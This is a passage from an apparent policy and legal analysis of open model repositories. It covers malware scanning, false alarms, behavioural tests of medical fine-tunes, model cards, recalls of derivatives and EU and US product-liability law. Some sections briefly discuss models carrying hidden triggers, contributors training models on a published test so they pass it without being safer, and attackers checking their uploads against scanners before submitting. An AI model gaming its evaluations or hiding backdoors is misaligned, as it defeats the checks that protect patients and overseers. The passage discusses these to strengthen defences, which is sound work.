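A scanner can also seem more accurate than it is by leaving out difficult files. In *Beyond F1* (2026), ModelScan reached a clear verdict on 67 of 135 groups of files and made no mistakes on those 67. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that a general antivirus program used by Hugging Face returned "No issue" for every malicious model in its tests, because the program was not designed to find this kind of attack. If a scanner cannot read a file, or does not look for the relevant danger, the download page should show "not checked".

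Running more scanners finds more malware but also causes more false alarms. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined three scanners on a registry of add-ons for AI agents. Together, the scanners flagged 35,600 entries, but all three flagged only 468 of them. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives a file, so one false alarm is enough to make a harmless model look dangerous.

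### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose a repository has 10,000 models, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner that detects 95% of malicious models and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless ones:

Malicious models found: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

Staff would have to investigate about 209 alarms to find 9 or 10 malicious models, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the assumed rate. DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would still produce about 70 false alarms.

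In practice, the ratio of false alarms to malicious models can be much higher. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and the scanners together flagged 565. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 8 were malicious. ModelShield had found 5 of the 8.

ModelShield also scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face over six weeks in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about 4 in every 10,000. PickleScan detected only 23 of them and ModelScan only 12. This comparison favors ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed. But some of the models that other scanners missed were serious threats. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

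False alarms also affect users. About a third of the popular Pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned carried a "caution" label, according to Qin and colleagues' figures. People who see that label often and never come to harm will probably learn to ignore it.

When ModelShield continued scanning over the summer, it found one malicious model within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads. A host would protect more people by scanning each model before publishing it. ModelShield typically takes about 12 seconds per model, and one copy can process nearly 5,000 a day, so contributors would hardly notice the delay. The main burden is the time people spend investigating alarms.

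### Small and large repositories

A small host can investigate every alarm. AIKosh had 273 models in February 2026, according to PIB. At a 2% false-alarm rate, scanning all of them would produce five or six false alarms, which one person could probably resolve within a few days.

AIKosh could even afford to have people review each model thoroughly. If each review took two days, the 273 models would take 546 person-days, or about two and a half people working for a year. AIKosh has since added about 15 models a month, which would take another 30 person-days a month. The expense would be noticeable but small for a government that subsidises computing for hundreds of AI projects, even if it also had to pay outside pharmacists to review the medical models.

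Hugging Face hosts about three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). If each model took two days to review, the work would take six million person-days, or about 27,000 people working for a year. Even the automatic scan would produce about 60,000 false alarms if its false-alarm rate were 2%.

A hub that size could still have people review the models that reach the most users. If Hugging Face had required a person to review each repository before it appeared on the trending list, that person could have noticed that the top one was not from OpenAI.

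### Testing what a model says and does

None of these malware scanners would have protected the clinic's patient, because the volunteer's merge did nothing unusual to the computer that ran it. To find a missing drug warning, someone has to use the model and judge its output. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the European watchdog AI Forensics. It tried nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Hugging Face could have run the same test, since it required no special tricks.

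How many questions a tester needs depends on how often the model fails. If it fails on a share p of relevant questions, the chance that n independent questions reveal at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that leaves out the drug warning 5% of the time has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 questions. If it leaves out the warning only once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 questions to have the same chance of seeing the fault. A small test can therefore find common faults but gives little evidence about rare ones.

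The test questions also have to resemble those that patients ask. A model might correctly answer "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and still recommend ibuprofen when a patient on warfarin asks what to take for back pain. The clinic's patient asked the second kind of question, so a test with only the first kind could have missed the fault.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in malware scanning, because accidental faults are much more common than malware. Of the 16 models that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, 15 refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. If 30 out of 100 medical derivatives had lost their drug warnings, a test with the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate as before would flag 28 or 29 faulty models and one or two sound ones. Nearly every alarm would be real, so the host would not need a long investigation before asking the contributor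 to fix the model.

Behavioural tests are less reliable when contributors try to cheat. If the consortium published its test of drug warnings, a contributor could train a model on those questions, and the model might then pass without being any safer. A host could guard against this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them from time to time. It could still publish the others so that honest contributors can test their models first.

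Hidden triggers are much harder to find. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, and a host that tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to test them all. Researchers can instead look for signs of a trigger in the model's parameters or internal activity, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

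### Measuring how much a host can catch

Published detection rates mostly come from researchers testing tools, often their own, on files they already know about. A public repository needs to know how much its own staff would catch day to day, including from attackers who prepare carefully. Ali and Case point out that attackers can run the available scanners on their own files before uploading them.

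One way to find out what a repository can detect would be to run a blind trial on a copy of it. An independent team would submit 1,000 models, including 50 with malware, 50 medical models that had accidentally lost their drug warnings and 50 with hidden triggers. The rest would be ordinary uploads. The people who prepared the malware would have the same scanners as the host. Staff would run their usual checks without knowing which models had faults, and the team would record which faults the staff found, how many false alarms they raised and how long the checks took.

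Fifty models of each kind would be enough for a useful answer. If staff found 45 of the 50 models without drug warnings, their true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. The trial would include a much higher proportion of malware than a real repository does, so the team would have to recalculate the share of alarms that are false for a realistic number of malicious uploads, as in the example with 10,000 models.

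If staff found most of the lost drug warnings in two days or less per model, it would be reasonable to require a repository the size of AIKosh to test medical models before listing them. If they found only a few of the hidden triggers, it would be unfair to blame a repository for missing one, however much it had spent on checks. A poor result on malware would be a good reason for repositories to stop accepting Pickle files and separate programs.

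## Whether information and fixes reach those downstream

A test at the repository protects the clinic only if the clinic learns the result. It is hard to blame the university or the volunteer for losing a safety property if nobody told them the model had it, so the case for holding modifiers responsible depends on their receiving that information with the model. Developers and hosts can also learn of a fault after release, but a duty to correct it achieves little if the correction reaches only those who downloaded the original model.

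### What model cards contain

People who modify a model learn about it mainly from its model card, the description on its download page. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the cards for words linked to the risks in a US government framework, such as information security and harmful bias. They also recorded each model's licence and whether it had a use policy, which sets out the uses the developer forbids.

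| Feature | Models, of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Permissive open-source licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The safety figure probably makes the cards look more useful than they are. A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a general disclaimer. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain only disclaimers, such as a statement that the model "may generate harmful content". A university that read such a disclaimer would not learn that the original model gave drug warnings, or that it should check whether its own version still did.

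More popular models did not have better documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google tending to contain many of these words and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models few. But all 500 models were very popular, so the study cannot show how well people document obscure ones like the volunteer's merge.

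Developers also rarely explain which other models they used to build theirs, for example to write training text or grade answers. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that prioritizes this history and makes benchmark scores optional. For the clinic, test results matter at least as much, because even a complete history would not reveal a missing drug warning.

Longer technical reports have similar gaps. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. Other developers may have run such tests privately, but people who modify the models can't use unpublished results.

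One objection to requiring more disclosure is that people ignore it, as they do most privacy notices. Chae and colleagues reply that people who read model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is true of the university but less true of a clinic with a part-time IT contractor. The clinic would probably find one sentence saying that the model wasn't tested on drug interactions more useful than ten pages about training methods.

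### Why use policies often fail to bind

If the consortium had published a use policy that banned medical advice without professional supervision, the clinic would have broken it, but the consortium would probably have struggled to enforce it.

An open-source licence is a permission under copyright law, so it takes effect without anyone agreeing to it. A use policy restricts people, and it generally binds them only if they accept it or at least have clear notice of it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the shop's website only linked to. Chae and colleagues found no use policy they could count for nearly four in five of the models they examined. Alibaba has one for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

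The licence may also contradict the policy. A developer who publishes a list of banned uses beside Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, is trying to take back part of the broad permission the licence grants. Copyright also may not cover model weights, since it requires a human author. Even if a policy is binding, the developer usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

Some developers avoid the contradiction by writing the restrictions into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama. About 18% of the models had such a licence. A public consortium has less freedom to do this in Europe, where strict terms could disqualify it from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

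A licence could still help information reach people downstream. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who redistributes an altered version of a model to keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed, but not to explain the changes or repeat any tests. Chae and colleagues propose adapting the licence so that a model card takes the place of the copyright notice. If the university and the volunteer had been required to pass on the consortium's card, the clinic would have learned that someone had tested the original model for drug warnings. AIKosh already forbids people to remove references to a model's licence, and it could apply the same rule to test results.

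### Ingredient lists for software and AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a hospital with SBOMs for its software can search them instead of inspecting every computer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the current general guide, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), with agencies from 13 other countries. Its minimum elements include each component's name, version, producer, licence and fingerprint. Under the guide, SBOM authors should mark missing information "unknown", so that readers do not take a gap to mean there is nothing to report.

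This kind of list works poorly for models because it records a dependency only where one component needs another to work. An adapter needs its original model, so the list would show the connection. A fine-tuned or merged model runs without the models it was made from, so its list could be complete without naming them.

CISA adds no fields for AI in this guide and refers readers to separate guidance. The agency had argued in 2023 that ingredient lists should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published voluntary minimum elements for AI. India's national cybersecurity response team, CERT-In (2025), had already published a list of 19 elements. CERT-In belongs to the same ministry as AIKosh.

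The table shows what a useful record of the clinic's merged model would contain, and where it would fit in each list.

| Information | Merged model's record | G7 | CERT-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent models | The university's model and the conversational fine-tune | Model description | No specific field |
| Adapters | None | No specific field | No specific field |
| Merging method | Equal average of the two | No specific field | No specific field |
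| Data | The medical text and the conversations | Ten dataset fields | Data source and datasets |
| Tests | Drug warnings tested on the original only | Known limitations and security metrics | Performance metrics |
| Exact version | Fingerprint of the merged file | Fingerprint field | Version and digital signature |

The G7 version is better for tracing models. It lets an author record that one component is "largely derived" from another, and its model description covers both the model a developer fine-tuned and any known derivatives. But software may not be able to follow the chain if contributors enter this as free text. CERT-In's guidelines have a field for environmental impact but none for the parent model, and they treat lineage tracking as a best practice. They recommend that suppliers provide a list with every AI system they sell to the government, but AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New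 BOM Guidelines* (2025) points out that the guidelines are not legally binding.

The G7 list is likely to change as AI does, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. A public repository could already add the missing fields to its upload form: the fingerprint of each parent model and adapter, the strength of each adapter or share of each merged model, and the model version used in each test.

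The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns, however, that lists do little for security unless organisations connect them to tools such as vulnerability scanners and published warnings.

### How long Log4Shell lasted

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software component Log4j, is the best-known test of whether software fixes reach users. Programs use Log4j to record their activity, and thousands of software packages include it. If a program recorded a specially written line of text, Log4j could fetch code from an attacker's server and run it. Attackers could use this to take over anything from web servers to industrial control systems, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

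The flaw became public on 9 December. A corrected version was available by the next day, but the fix was incomplete, and Apache released three more versions by the end of the month.

Finding the vulnerable copies took much longer than writing the fix. Log4j often came inside a product an organisation had bought, sometimes several layers down, and there was no "customer list" of everyone who had it, according to Tech Newsday's *Attackers Are Still Exploiting Log4j Flaw, Cyber Review Board Warns* (2022). The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, which is about 20 people working for a year.

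The board, a panel that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, spoke to nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. By July 2022 it had seen no sign of a major attack that used the flaw, and attackers were exploiting it less than experts had predicted.

In December 2023, two years after the fix, the security company Veracode reported that 2.8% of about 38,000 applications containing Log4j still used a version open to Log4Shell. The organisations that owned these applications had them scanned for flaws, so the share elsewhere was probably higher. Still, this is fairly good evidence that an upstream fix can reach most users when the danger is widely known and the fix is simple, though a public consortium that found a fault in its model could not count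 on either condition.

### Recalling the clinic's model

Suppose that the volunteer's merge had kept the drug warnings, but that the consortium's original model had a flaw of its own. It warns patients who mention warfarin but not those who use a brand name, such as Coumadin. A recall would have five steps:

1. A pharmacist reports the flaw. The consortium repeats the test and records exactly which version fails.
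2. The consortium issues a notice. Software advisories commonly use four statuses, which CERT-In also recommends for AI: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. The original is affected. Each derivative starts as under investigation, because further training may have removed the flaw by accident.
3. The ministry identifies the derivatives. Its records connect the original to the university's model and the conversational fine-tune, and connect both of those to the merge.
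4. Someone retests each derivative. At half a day per test, 40 derivatives would take 20 working days.
5. The ministry warns the clinic, which switches off the assistant or adds a drug-interaction checker until it has a better model.

At AIKosh, the third step would be the weakest, because links between models are voluntary and unverified. AIKosh's terms describe linking as a way to help people discover a contributor's work, so it mainly benefits whoever made the earlier model. A missing link could leave the clinic without a warning, which is more serious than the half a day a false link might waste on an unnecessary test.

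Small gaps add up along the chain. Let q be the chance that any one link is present and correct, including the clinic's own record of which model it uses, and assume that the links are independent. The notice can reach the merged model through either of its parents, and each route has two links. The chance that it reaches the clinic is:

q × [1 − (1 − q²)²]

If 95% of a repository's links are present, the notice reaches the clinic 94% of the time. That falls to 70% if 80% of the links are present. If half are missing, it falls to 22%, so about 78% of clinics in this position would not receive the notice.

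Software can sometimes fill the gaps by comparing models' weights. Casper and colleagues report that comparing two models takes little compute, but that mapping a whole platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A recall is easier because the host only has to compare each model with the faulty original. For AIKosh's 329 models, a recall would take 328 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 53,956.

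Current methods for inferring lineage are mostly designed for models with one parent and do not yet handle merged models properly. They might still detect that the volunteer's model resembles the original, since both its parents came from the original, but the host could not rely on this. They are also poor at recognising a model trained on another model's answers, because the two may have completely different internal layouts.

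Fingerprints can't identify derivatives either, because they match only exact copies. If the clinic's supplier had compressed the merge to 4 bits, the merge's fingerprint in a notice would not match the clinic's file. The supplier would have to record which model it compressed.

The last step requires a way to contact the clinic. The consortium could reach the university through the downloader details that AIKosh may share with contributors, but the clinic downloaded the volunteer's model, so any details shared would go to the volunteer. If the volunteer had lost interest or changed email address, the warning would not reach the clinic unless AIKosh contacted it directly. AIKosh does not promise in its terms that anyone will correct errors.

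The recall could therefore fail even if the consortium did everything right. It would then be unfair to hold the consortium responsible for the clinic's continued use of the model, or to blame the clinic for ignoring a notice it never received. The ministry could most easily have prevented this by requiring contributors to name parent models and by sending warnings itself.

### Why correcting the original does not correct its derivatives

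To fix the Log4j vulnerability, an organisation could usually replace one component without changing the rest of the program. But a model's parameters have no separate part that contains its knowledge of warfarin, and each fine-tuned model has a complete new set of parameters.

Write the original model's parameters as θ₀ and the university's changes as Δ₁. The university's model is θ₀ + Δ₁. If the consortium later releases a corrected original, θ₀ + c, the university's file does not change. The university could try adding the correction itself:

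θ₀ + Δ₁ + c

This may work, but the consortium tested c on its own model, not on one with the university's changes. When Seth and colleagues tried a similar repair, adding the effect of safety training to fine-tuned models, it restored only some of the lost refusals. Someone would have to test the university's model again after adding the correction.

Merging makes this harder. Suppose the university adds the correction but the stranger who made the conversational fine-tune does not. If the volunteer averages the two again, the new merge is:

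½(θ₀ + Δ₁ + c) + ½(θ₀ + Δ₂) = θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂ + ½c

Only half of the correction reaches the merged model, and that half may not be enough to restore the warning. The volunteer could add the other half directly, but would first have to know it was missing.

The more reliable method is to repeat every step from the corrected original. This would take little computing power, with the university's fine-tune needing only a few hours on one modern AI chip and the merge a few minutes. But the university must have kept its training data and settings, and both the stranger and the volunteer must be willing to repeat their work. The new versions would also need testing, because the same training can have different effects on a slightly different model.

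Adapters are the easiest modification to carry over to a corrected model, since a user can detach one from the old model and attach it to the new one. However, the modifier trained the adapter to work with the old parameters. A compressed copy is also fairly easy to replace, provided somebody compresses the corrected model.

Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on the same few original models, one flaw can cause failures across all of them. That is a good reason to require developers to report faults promptly, even if they cannot repair the models derived from theirs.

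A warning is also much easier to pass on than a correction. If somebody told the clinic about the Coumadin flaw, it could add a drug-interaction checker the same afternoon and protect its patients without new parameters. Requiring the consortium to publish the flaw and a test for it would therefore be more realistic than requiring it to fix every model that inherited the flaw.

### A practice recall

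A public host could test how well notices reach downstream users by holding a practice recall. It would choose an original model with many derivatives and send a notice, clearly marked as an exercise, asking everyone who uses the model or a derivative to confirm receipt.

Counting the replies would not show how many users the host had failed to reach. An independent team could first find 50 organisations that use derivatives of the model, for example through government purchasing records, without naming them to the host. It could then ask each one whether it had received the notice within a week and whether it had recognised that the notice applied to it.

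The host should also check its lineage records by picking 100 derivatives at random, asking the contributors for evidence of the parent models, and comparing the weights where possible. If the records were right for 80 of them, the share of correct records across the repository would probably be between 71% and 87%. The host could follow up with every contributor who didn't reply, since abandoned models are likely to have the worst records.

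A third trial would test whether a correction developed for the original model also works in its derivatives. The consortium would fix a known flaw in its original, add the same correction to 50 derivatives, and run the drug-warning test on each before and after. It would also need to check that the correction had not made the models worse in other ways, such as by lowering their scores on medical examinations.

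If 45 of the 50 organisations received and understood the notice, it would be reasonable to require developers to issue such notices and to hold deployers responsible for ignoring them. If the notice reached only 10, the host would need to require better lineage records and contact details before anyone could fairly blame a clinic for using a recalled model. If the correction fixed the original model but few of its derivatives, a warning and a test would help the clinic far more than a new version of the original.

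## How liability law treats makers of components

Even if no recall notice ever reached the clinic, the patient could sue. To decide who pays, the court would apply the law on products that hurt someone because of a part inside them. Depending on the case, the maker of the part, the firm that built it into the product, or both may have to pay. Neither a disclaimer on a download page nor the EU AI Act's definition of a provider would settle the question.

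### Strict liability for software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under it, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. EU countries must bring the directive into force by 9 December 2026, and it covers products first supplied or used after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new, until the European Union corrected it in May 2026.

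The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a borrower denied a loan because of a biased model would have to rely on another law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and who its intended users are. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen saying answers may be wrong would not protect the maker of a defective AI medical assistant.

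However, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 rules. Bad advice about ibuprofen from an AI assistant looks rather similar. It probably differs because the assistant produces the advice by running software, which the directive recognises can cause damage "through its execution", while a newspaper prints advice somebody wrote.

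Patients can rarely show what went wrong inside a model, so the directive eases their burden of proof. Once a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. But these disclosure rules apply only between the patient and the defendant. If nobody sued the volunteer, the patient's access to the merging recipe would depend on national law.

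### Who pays for a defective part

The directive defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that is built into a product or connected to it. That definition probably covers a file of weights, even if a court decided that weights are not software.

If one company sells a model, a second builds it into an assistant, and a fault in the model injures someone, the injured person can claim full compensation from either company. The two companies then divide the cost under national law. If the first is bankrupt, the second bears all of it. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, but they have more freedom in contracts with each other. For example, a small software supplier and its customer can agree that the customer will not seek the money back from the supplier.

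The supplier of the model has several possible defences:

- **The fault lies in the finished product.** The model might have given the drug warning, only for the assistant's interface to cut off every answer after 50 words.
- **The defect probably arose later.** The supplier must prove this, and it does not help if the defect came from an update or modification within the supplier's control.
- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** This depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the supplier knew. Researchers have reported since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, so a supplier would struggle to call such a loss undiscoverable.

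If the model's maker is outside the EU, whoever first supplies the model commercially in the EU can be liable as its importer. A commercial distributor becomes liable only if no responsible party in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into use in a business, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial changes, that threshold applies. Otherwise, to count as substantial, a change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing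 one or increase the risk.

The second condition looks at danger, which the AI Act's one-third computing test ignores. A fine-tune that cost a few cents could meet it.

Oddly, under the first condition, medical fine-tuning may no longer count as a substantial change if a careful developer lists it in its risk assessment, because the developer has then foreseen it. Schnurr notices a similar problem in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, where providers can choose how broadly to write their initial assessment and so influence who must reassess the system after a change. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare a change with. Many modifiers would be manufacturers anyway, because the directive also counts anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it as one.

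A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product the modification did not affect. This rule makes sense for a car with a new radio, but it fits a fine-tuned model poorly because fine-tuning can change every parameter, and even an adapter can change any answer.

Read literally, the directive could make a company that releases a model under an open licence liable for defects that strangers introduce. It places a modification within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 permits anyone to modify the work. Under the directive, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it, but that passage concerns adding components, not changing the product itself. A court would probably hesitate to hold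 one company liable for thousands of changes it never saw, but the text does not rule it out.

### Free software and public money

The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It defines commercial activity much as the Cyber Resilience Act does. Sharing software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, but it becomes commercial if the supplier asks for a price or for certain personal data. Supply by a non-profit organisation is, in principle, not commercial.

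A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the software's developer is not. A firm that saves millions by downloading a free model therefore also takes on the risk that the model is faulty. This makes sense because the firm earns the money, chooses how to use the model and can buy insurance.

It is less clear whether a public consortium acts commercially. Public funding alone does not decide it. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid that another public hospital had made. The hospitals' owner argued that a tax-funded health service has no economic purpose, but the Court of Justice held that the owner could still be liable. The new directive follows this approach and covers products made for a service "financed by public funds".

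The Danish hospitals made the fluid and used it to treat a particular patient, while a consortium that publishes weights only offers a file to anyone who wants it. The passage on non-profit software therefore seems closer to the consortium's case. That could change if the consortium sold support for the model, or if a member company released the model as part of its business. A free release by a company like Arcee would be harder to defend as non-commercial, because the directive covers commercial supply whether or not anyone pays.

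The directive defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity. A consortium that gave away a model under a research-only licence might not qualify for the open-source exemption but still not be liable, because it never placed the model on the market.

### Countries that have not yet changed their laws

Many EU countries will miss the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in late summer 2026, three member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria closed its consultation on 12 November but had no government bill before parliament by 4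 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Delays in implementing the directive affect patients unequally. The Court of Justice has held that people can enforce a sufficiently clear unimplemented directive against a public body, such as the health authority in *Marshall* (1986), but not against a private party (*Faccini Dori*, 1994). If a country misses the deadline, a patient of a public hospital there might therefore be able to use the new rules, while a patient of a private clinic would have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The clinic's patient might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

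National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects nobody could have discovered, while manufacturers in Germany will mostly still have a defence in such cases. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for injured people to benefit from the presumptions about proof.

### The American rule for component makers

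Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 5 makes a commercial supplier of components liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
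2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A supplier of sound parts is therefore not responsible for every bad product that someone makes with them. Most components are designed to work inside some finished product, and ordinary cooperation with that product's maker does not make the supplier responsible for it. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida held that a company did not substantially participate just by working with the carmaker Saturn to design seats for its cars.

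By that standard, a developer that publishes a guide to fine-tuning is probably safe from liability, but one that spends months adapting its model for a particular clinic may not be.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A court has applied section 5 to the developer of a language model's underlying technology. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company.

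In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the plaintiff's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and considered only whether they would be enough to win. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character Technologies' app was invented and first built at Google. She also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and supplied specialised computing without which the app could not exist. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker that had substantially participated in integrating its component into the app.

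A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Public developers may take some comfort from a short passage in the order, but a consortium that releases model weights could not safely assume that the passage covers it. The court explained that if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to what Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. It relied on an earlier case in which a maker of generic medicines had copied another company's label. Downloading a model's weights is different from copying a published design, because the person who downloads them gets the actual component.

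The court also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker. It distinguished Google's tailored computing services from routine services that anyone can use, which do not count as substantial assistance. A repository that offers every visitor the same downloads looks much more like a routine service.

US law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Garcia's claims survived because they concerned the app's design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* quotes the court as saying that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as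 constitutionally protected speech.

In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed the court's reasoning. The order shows what a plaintiff can plead, but it doesn't bind other courts.

### Negligence and later changes

Someone who is not strictly liable can still be liable for carelessness. The EU directive leaves national fault law in place, so an unpaid volunteer it exempts could still be sued under that law. The injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm.

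A separate proposed EU law would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

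The classic American case on carelessness with components is *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). A wooden wheel on a Buick collapsed and injured the car's owner. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weakness. The court left open whether an injured person could sue the wheel's maker. It noted that a bad part usually becomes dangerous only if the firm that assembles the product also fails to inspect it.

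Modern courts let people sue makers of parts, but they often have to decide whether someone else's later act breaks the causal link between the maker's carelessness and the harm. That depends mostly on whether the later act was foreseeable. If a developer carelessly releases a model with a dangerous fault, and a clinic foreseeably fails to notice it, the developer usually remains liable along with the clinic. If the clinic discovers the fault and uses the model anyway, a court is more likely to hold only the clinic liable.

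Foreseeability would therefore rarely protect a public developer that invites people to fine-tune its model. The developer has a better defence at an earlier step, where the injured person must identify something it did carelessly. If it tested the model and released it in good order, there may be nothing to identify. A patient's most promising argument is that the developer knew the model's warnings often disappeared after fine-tuning and did not tell anyone. A developer that runs trial fine-tunes and keeps the results private would be easier to sue than one that never runs them, although a court could also find it careless not to run them.

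### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other things. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

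Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies a system can be liable as if it were the developer. This covers deliberate changes that the developer did not authorise or anticipate. Open-weight models would cause the same difficulty as in the EU, because an open licence arguably authorises every change in advance. A clinic that fine-tuned such a model could then argue that it had not substantially modified it, leaving the patient to pursue the original developer. The rule is aimed at deployers, so it is unclear how it would affect a volunteer who only uploads a file.

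### The clinic's patient in an EU court

Suppose a private clinic launches its assistant in January 2027, in a country that has implemented the directive. Everyone earlier in the chain gave their model away.

| Party | Patient's claim | Best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Strict liability as the assistant's manufacturer | Bad advice is information, not a product | Liable for the full loss |
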